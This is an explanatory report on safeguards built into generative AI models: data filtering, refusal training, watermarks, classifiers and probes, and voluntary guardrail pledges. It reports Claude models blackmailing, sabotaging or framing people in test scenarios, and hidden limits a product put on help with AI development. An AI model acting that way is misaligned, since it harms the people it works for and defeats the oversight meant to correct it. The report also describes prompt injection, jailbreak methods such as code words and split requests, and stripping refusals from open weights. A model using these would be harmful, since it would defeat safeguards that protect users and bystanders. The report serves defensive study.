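# Security measures built into generative AI models and the role of voluntary guardrails

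## What do "security by design" and "voluntary guardrail" mean for a generative model?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. A model that can help a student with chemistry homework may also help someone make a poison, so the companies behind these systems add safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures to prevent, detect or limit misuse. Misuse means using a model to cause harm, for instance through fraud, breaking into computers, sexual images of real people or work on weapons. Companies mostly decide for themselves which safeguards to add. A safeguard or limit that a company adopts without a legal duty is a voluntary guardrail. Security by design is an older idea from ordinary software that the maker should build protection into a product from the first design choices and should bear the burden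 of keeping it secure, rather than leaving that to the user.

### How a model reaches its users

The developer, the company that trains the model, first collects a very large number of examples, many of them from the internet, and cleans and filters them. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, whenever its output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Refusal training, which teaches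 a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, happens mostly at this stage.

A trained model is a file of weights and some code to run it, and much of its security depends on where that file is stored. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes two arrangements. Large models usually stay on a server, and people reach them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests and receive answers. The company running the server can limit the number of requests, filter them, and replace the model without its customers doing anything. Smaller models often ship inside an app or a device, where anyone who can get at the files can copy them. Some developers also publish the weights for download, and anyone who has the weights of such an open-weight model can run and alter it.

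A model is only one part of the product a person uses. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing and web access. The deployer, the company that offers the model to users in a product, may be the developer or a different firm. When a shop runs its customer service bot on another company's model, the developer controls the training data, the weights and any checks on its API. The shop writes the bot's standing instructions, chooses which customer records and tools the bot can access, and decides who may log in, while the customer controls what they type.

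### From secure software to secure models

Later AI guidance builds on the version of security by design in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in April 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The agencies complained that software makers shipped products, waited for flaws to turn up, and left customers to install the repairs at their own expense. Makers of a secure-by-design product treat the customer's security as a business goal before development begins. A secure-by-default product is safe out of the box at no extra charge, and the agencies compared its protections to the seatbelts in a new car. They asked makers to take ownership of their customers' security, to be open about flaws, and to put senior executives in charge of security.

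The agencies conceded that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities. Their case is that many flaws come from a small number of root causes, which a maker can remove. For example, a company that moves to a memory-safe programming language gets rid of a whole family of bugs.

Security by design was extended to AI within months. In August 2023, two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and that its makers owe customers the same care. In October, CISA (2023) widened its original guidance to cover makers of AI systems and models. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA released the "Guidelines for secure AI system development", co-published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and agencies from fifteen other countries. The guidelines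 apply the same three principles to design, development, deployment and operation. They put the burden on the provider because users further down the supply chain usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of a model they did not build. Under the guidelines, a provider that cannot remove a risk should at least tell those users what they are accepting. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the guidelines, which are voluntary.

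Much of the older security practice carried over easily: access controls, supplier checks, logging, safe default settings, incident plans, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail before outsiders do. The six elements of Google's Secure AI Framework of June 2023 likewise mostly extend existing defences to AI. There is a good argument for starting with these measures, because, as Lai and Spring pointed out, an attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft an input to do so but can also break into the server, which attackers already know how to do.

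Methods for repairing flaws carried over to generative models much less well. In an SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites, an attacker types a database command into a form and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data and never as a command. Prompt injection looks similar. For example, a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV to approve him, and the recruiter's AI system follows it. Google suggested in 2023 that organisations could adapt their SQL defences, such as cleaning up inputs, to help against this attack.

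In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data, so there may never be an equivalent of the parameterised query. This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, but it seems right to conclude that designers should assume somebody will fool the model, restrict what the system can do when that happens, and not use a language model if the remaining risk is still too high. This is still security by design, but the designer has to treat the model as a part that can't be fully trusted.

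Even when a flaw in a model can be repaired, the process differs from patching ordinary software. An engineer can fix a faulty line of code and send out a patch, but a model's behaviour depends on more weights than anyone could analyse by hand, and Google warns that any change can have large and unpredictable effects elsewhere. A serious correction may require new data and retraining, which takes weeks or months. In the meantime, developers intercept the troublesome class of requests and return a stock message. Testing is also harder because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one clean result proves little.

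Another, less discussed mismatch is that CISA's principles protect the customer against an attacker, while in a case of misuse the customer is the attacker and the victim is often someone who has never opened the app. The November 2023 guidelines briefly ask providers to prevent malicious use of their systems, but they leave safety tests out of scope. A company could follow nearly all of this guidance and still end up with a model that is very hard to steal but writes scam letters on request.

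### Three aims under one word

Companies and governments use "security" to cover at least three jobs: stopping people from misusing the model, protecting the model from theft and tampering, and keeping the model's own actions within bounds. The third matters most for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) sets out Google's rules for agents: each needs a well-defined human controller, limited powers, and actions that people can observe.

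*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, and security concerns deliberate attack. A defence against accidents can fail completely against an attacker. In the paper's example, a message is sent over a noisy line with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which reveals accidental garbling. An attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

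The distinction is useful, but misuse does not fit it well, and Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two fields overlap. Their example of misuse on the security side is an attacker who uses a crafted prompt to get past a model's filters. An input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent is called a jailbreak. But a fraudster who simply asks for a scam letter and receives one has not broken into anything, and the harm is not accidental. In this case, it is more helpful to ask what the person was trying to do than which field the failure belongs to.

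This confusion appears in official documents. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 lists testing for misuse under "Safety" and the protection of unreleased weights under "Security". Google makes a similar distinction in its reward programme for people who report flaws. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct complaints about harmful content to the product's feedback button instead of the programme, because the remedy is further training of the whole model. This division is sensible, but it means that a company's claim to have "secured" its model may be unrelated to what the model will help people do.

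The three jobs depend on one another. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that run on the company's servers. A stranger can send an email with a hidden instruction that makes an agent forward its owner's private files, and to the owner this outside attack looks like misbehaviour by the model.

### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

The loosest arrangement is a company's own policy. Several developers publish safety frameworks that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards and security controls once a model reaches "High" capability in areas such as biology or cyberattacks. At "Critical" capability, it requires a halt to further development until stricter standards are in place. Each developer writes and interprets its own framework and can change it, and no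 standardised external audit checks compliance.

Companies also act jointly, as in the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry alliance to which Google has donated its map of AI risks. The coalition is more a place to develop common methods than a commitment about any particular model. A joint pledge adds some pressure from competitors, who can see when a company falls behind.

A pledge brokered by a government carries more weight because the government can also regulate the signatories or buy from them. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its terms as internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety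 pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarizing the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Yet the White House was already considering making the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine), and a company that signs under that prospect is not choosing entirely freely. The framework that the US government and the leading AI companies agreed in August 2026 is even harder to classify. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was voluntary and that the government was not publishing the rules, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much choice the companies had.

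The voluntary guardrails closest to law are codes that a law refers to. The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, gives developers a way to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers may decline to sign it, but they must then meet the Act's obligations another way.

A document can move along this scale. Some of the first safety frameworks came from companies that had signed an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These frameworks are company policies, but California's SB 53 now sets transparency requirements for such frameworks.

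### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a man wants to get into strangers' bank accounts. He opens a chat app and asks it to write a text message that appears to come from a well-known bank, with a link to a fake login page.

The first layer, filtering the training data, was applied before he arrived, and it does little here because genuine bank messages are harmless and common. He needs an account, and the terms of use forbid fraud. When he presses send, a separate model called an input classifier labels his request as allowed or not allowed. If the request passes, it goes to the main model along with the deployer's standing instructions, and refusal training should lead the model to decline. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the draft. If the app can also send messages or register web addresses, limits on its tools apply too. Later, monitoring of the logs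 may reveal an account that has asked for messages from forty different banks, and the company can suspend it and warn others. Outside the company's control, phone networks filter spam and banks question unusual transfers.

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting it so that the failure of one safeguard does less damage. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, only one in a thousand would get through all three, provided their failures were independent, which they are not. If the man asks for a polite payment reminder from a bank and, in a separate conversation, for a practice login page for a web design course, each request looks harmless at every layer that checks it alone. Tightening the filters also risks more false positives, which are harmless requests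 blocked by mistake. The bank's own fraud team, for example, may want the original scam text to train its staff.

He can also leave the app and download an open-weight model. If he runs it on his own computer, he has no account to suspend and nobody reads the logs. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, and he can alter the weights.

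## Which safeguards are put into the model before release?

Before releasing a model, its developer can filter the training text to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The developer can also reward the model for refusing dangerous requests during training, though this leaves the knowledge in the weights. If the model makes pictures, sound or video, the developer can arrange for each output to carry a mark that identifies it as artificial. The mark can help people recognise a fake photograph, but it does not prevent anyone from making one.

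### Filtering the training data

Nobody can read the hundreds of millions of documents in a training set, so a program scores each one for how dangerous it looks. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A stricter threshold removes more weapons material, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. They compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents written by a language model. The most accurate was a large model given written instructions, but it cost too much to run on the whole training set, so they used a small model trained for the task. When they added the large model as a second check, the resulting model did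 slightly better on weapons questions than one with no filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. This removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which was only 8.7 percentage points.

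A stronger result came the same month from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered that text. They wanted to remove knowledge that serves as a proxy for bioweapons expertise, such as related virology and genetic techniques that are harmless in themselves.

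The filter has two stages. The team used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents. A text search then let through every training document with fewer than two of those terms, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, screened the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

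A model can score 46% on the standard test by picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and in this version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filter also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though by less than the best existing method applied after training. The team found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology.

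The study is best known for testing whether an attacker who has the weights could train the missing knowledge back in. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after the original training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anybody who can run 100 can probably run more. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training material. The biology documents they used belong to a collection of data and test questions that cost over $200,000 to make.

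A newer experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), had much less encouraging results. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of a training set, for models of up to about one billion weights. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles after further training on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Glarou and Jaggi raised this to about two million tokens by adjusting the weights at regular intervals during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. That is a twentyfold improvement, but still only 0.01% as much text as the model was pre-trained on.

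The two studies do not contradict each other outright. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model can probably get better at that by picking up the style and vocabulary before it can answer hard questions. Their models were also smaller and their subject was broader. But 300 million tokens is not a reliable general estimate of how much training data it takes to undo a filter.

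The useful knowledge lost to a filter is mostly in subjects close to its target. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, the error on biology questions rose about a third as much as the error on medical ones, while the error on general questions barely changed. One way to lose less is to cut passages instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) blanked out individual medical tokens and kept the text around them. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents, which a document-level filter would easily miss. Their method reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training compute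 to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered one.

It is hard to tell how much of this the large developers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, mentions filtering to reduce personal information. In a separate public summary of the training data, OpenAI vaguely describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future training runs.

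Filtering training data is suited to removing precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not common skills such as writing a bank message. It also does not reliably improve a model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which models trained on less toxic text, and then trained for safety, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model needs some examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to avoid it. This does not seem to apply to technical knowledge, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

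### Teaching the model to refuse

Refusal training starts from a written policy. Suppose one rule forbids messages that impersonate a bank to obtain passwords, but allows explanations of how such messages work. The developer turns the rule into examples, pairing a request for a scam text with a refusal and a request for warning signs with a list of them. People write some of these answers and other models write many more. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to predict the good answers token by token, the same way it learned to predict web text in pre-training.

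The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a new request, and a grader, often another model that has been given the policy, scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Beam's developer did both stages on a separate copy of the model, then trained the final version to imitate that copy and another trained for general ability.

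The effect of safety training depends heavily on what the grader rewards. If it only checks whether the model refused when it should have, the model learns to sort requests into good and bad. This works badly for a biology question where a general answer is harmless but a detailed protocol is not. A person with bad intentions can also word a request innocently. OpenAI now trains its models to give "safe completions". The grader scores the answer rather than the request, and the model scores highest by being as useful as the policy permits.

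A model trained only on example answers has to infer the rule behind them, and it may infer the wrong one, such as refusing every request that contains the word "poison". Developers can instead teach the policy itself to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The developer includes the policy in the prompt while the model works through requests, keeps the transcripts that apply it well, and trains the model on them with the policy deleted from the prompts. The model learns to recall the relevant rule and compare the request with it. OpenAI says this kind of reasoning makes models more helpful and better at resisting attempts to get around the rules.

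Anthropic has tested how much training examples improve when they include reasons, though it measured a model's own misconduct rather than misuse by a person. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its choice in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%. These explanations were part of the visible answer, and the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. The experiment therefore supports training on reasons, but does not show that reasoning before each answer makes a model behave better.

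The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, which makes the result more convincing. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

This work also offers a plausible explanation for why trained behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of chat without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to tests in which the model could use tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about badly behaved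 machines. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the model did not need to use the tools. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than its successors. Refusals of harmful requests probably have similar gaps, since they come from the same kind of training, but these experiments did not test them.

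OpenAI looks for such gaps by testing its models against some attackers it did not use in training. For GPT-6 Astra, it assembled jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and computer intrusion, half of them from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused at high rates and did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison slightly favors Astra, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also did better against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training, which is more persuasive evidence of improvement.

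OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad ends when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat app improved the model's behaviour, but customers who build their own apps without such instructions get little benefit from them.

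### Marking what the model makes

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. To watermark an image, a program changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The simplest method changes the last binary digit of each colour value, but ordinary image compression usually destroys the pattern. A more robust method spreads the pattern through the parts of the image that compression preserves. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing random noise, so its developer can put the pattern in the starting noise. Sound can be watermarked with a pattern too faint to hear, and video with a pattern across the frames.

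Metadata is a note attached to the file, which can name the tool that made the image. Anyone can edit a plain note, so the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, wrote a standard for signing it. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if someone changes the signed content. Anyone can still remove the note and signature together, for example by taking a screenshot, and social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

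A sturdy watermark usually survives a screenshot because it is in the picture itself. Heavy editing may remove it, and so may having another image model redraw the picture. Checking for a watermark also requires the right detector, which some companies do not make public, whereas C2PA offers a public tool for checking signatures. The two methods work better together, since a watermark can be used to find a signed record that is no longer attached to the file.

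Many image generators use neither metadata nor watermarks to mark their images. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 popular systems. They asked each for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one an obvious fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files and the companies' documentation for marks. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, five of them with a C2PA signature, and eight used a watermark. Google's Gemini used both. Metadata, the more common mark, is also the easier one to remove. The researchers would have missed any secret watermark that a company did not disclose, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

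Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on the picture, and five of those let the user remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

In a March 2025 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked the images, compared with eleven of the other 40 systems. Part of the reason is that marks get lost between developer and deployer. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which develop open-weight image models, use a watermarking program with some of their models, but the researchers could not find the watermark in many of the apps built on those models. Adoption may have risen since the study, which appeared well before the EU AI Act was due to make marking compulsory in August 2026.

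Even if every law-abiding company marked its images, gaps would remain. A picture without a mark may be a real photograph, or it may come from a system that doesn't add marks. A mark also hardly matters for some kinds of misuse, such as a fake sexual image of a classmate, which humiliates her even if it is marked as AI-generated.

### If someone else has the weights

If a thief copies a model's weights or the developer publishes them, the file contains both the refusal training and the knowledge it was meant to guard. A short round of retraining can remove the refusals, even if the person doing it intends no harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a more elaborate safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might train a model on its own documents.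 The same training did not weaken the safeguard in the filtered models.

Once someone else has a copy of the model, its pictures will carry a watermark only if the developer built the watermark into the weights, and further training can remove it. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model has made the picture, the new owner can leave that program out. They can also leave out signed metadata, because the signing happens outside the model.

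Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, because whoever obtains the model has to supply the missing information. But supplying it may be easy. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the safeguards they tested withstood the passage combined with retraining. They note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. Still, O'Brien has warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, and expects it to hold up less well as models get more capable.

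A developer also has to decide what to filter before pre-training, whereas it can redo refusal training in the weeks before a release. The filtered model then lacks that knowledge for everyone, including vaccine laboratories. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way around this. They added small modules to a network and steered most of what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code into a separate module for each. With a module deleted, the model performed much like one never trained on that material and resisted retraining about as well. One training run with four modules yields sixteen possible versions, so a company could give the virology module to a vetted laboratory and publish the weights without it. The largest model they tried had five billion weights, and Anthropic, which collaborated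 on the research, has not used the method in its production models. The method also would not protect against a thief who copied the complete file with all its modules.

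## Which checks run while people use the model?

Refusal training puts the safeguard inside the same network that an attacker is trying to manipulate. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add checks outside the model that score requests and answers as people use the product. It can retrain one of these checks without changing the main model, so it can respond faster when somebody finds a way to get past the safeguards.

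### Input and output classifiers

Input classifiers score each request, output classifiers score each answer, and the company blocks whatever scores above a threshold it has chosen. Google advises app developers to consider checking both requests and answers, since even a model trained for safety can produce something harmful.

Chat apps show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check that waits for the last word comes too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which an output classifier estimates, at every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

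The "constitution" in the title is a plain-English list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, it allowed explaining high-school chemistry but blocked help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team used a model without refusal training to write requests covering the whole list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They created more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they prompted a model to invent new attacks. They also added harmless material collected from contractors. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and regenerate the training data.

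Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, and estimates that 183 actively took part. Judging from usage logs, they spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

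None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the team required similar detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed, but this was because an engineering mistake let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat app, which made it useless as a product. The team then trained smaller classifiers with many more examples of harmless content and a new list that covered only chemical weapons. They tested these on automatically generated jailbreaks of kinds they had left out of the training data. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded to under 5%, from 86% with refusal training alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage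 points, and the computing needed to answer users rose by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the one that refused nearly half of all requests, while the usable one faced only automated attacks. The paper therefore gives good evidence that classifiers add a lot of protection to refusal training, but weaker evidence that a practical version would stop determined attackers.

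### Cascades and probes

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the earlier design. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to put it back together. The input classifier then never receives the question in one piece. An attacker can also ask for the answer in code words, for example with chemicals renamed as food flavourings, so that the output classifier detects nothing harmful. Tricks like these make the model less capable: two of them lowered its accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

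Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Code words are much easier to recognise next to the instructions that define them. But it used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, which already used a lot.

A cascade saves compute by screening everything with a fast check and sending only the suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. The first check doesn't refuse anybody, so the company can set it to flag a lot of harmless traffic. OpenAI also uses a cascade for biology, although its first check only determines whether the conversation is about biology.

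The cheapest check of all uses work that the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

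Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer often begins with something innocent, like the definition of a chemical. A probe trained to mark every token of that answer as harmful would learn to flag innocent openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

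In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. The pair worked better than two separate classifiers because their mistakes overlapped less. The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

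| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most solid result. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier, although some of the saving comes from newer small models and better engineering. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop has little to do with probes or cascades. The final system also refuses slightly more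 than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found about four, and a difference of three could be luck. No tester found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail. But expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

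### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate check raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Now the company sends the flagged requests to a second check, which catches 95% of the harmful ones that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so 47% of the flags are correct. However, the system now misses ten harmful requests instead of five.

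This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. They probably don't, because a vaccine researcher's question that confuses one classifier is likely to confuse another trained on similar examples. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the flags would be right. So it matters that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes.

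The 0.05% refusal rate in the 2026 paper covers all refusals, both correct and mistaken. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes, but hardly any users would notice.

How often a check is right also depends on who is asking. If one in a hundred requests from a group is harmful, the first check alone would be right about nine times out of ten. A company can therefore make fewer mistakes by using what it knows about an account. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into the checks on its Opus 5 models for this purpose.

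### What happens after a flag

If fewer than 1% of flags are right, banning an account after every flag would remove about a hundred innocent users for each guilty one. Companies therefore need milder responses when the evidence is weak.

When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block the answer and show a stock message. Anthropic began using a softer response for most flagged requests in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it has extra classifiers. These cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic had an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it, and told the user. Switching models makes a false alarm much less annoying, but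 it is only safe if the weaker model can't give seriously dangerous help. With the newer Fable 5.2, most flagged requests may still get a weaker model's answer, but Anthropic blocks some outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

A user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious, because the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. A paragraph on a web page can trigger one.

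Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on the model's help with developing advanced language models. After criticism from AI researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

Some safeguards affect how a person's later requests are handled. For example, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter refusals to users OpenAI has flagged. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. It tested this safeguard on cases of self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the person's intent.

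Human reviewers can read a flagged conversation and decide whether the classifier was right. The company can then suspend the account. Even for business customers whose conversations it does not store, Anthropic keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy. A banned user may open another account, though. Anthropic also reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some attempted misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, and banning such an account would shut out the victim.

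Companies also look for patterns across many requests, because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt and hopes that one gets through. Other attackers split a task across several accounts, so that each account's requests look like routine research.

### Who may read the conversations?

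To find these patterns, a company has to keep conversations for a while, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps, but many businesses had agreements under which it deleted their data straight away. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company began to require 30 days' storage for everyone and promised not to train models on the data.

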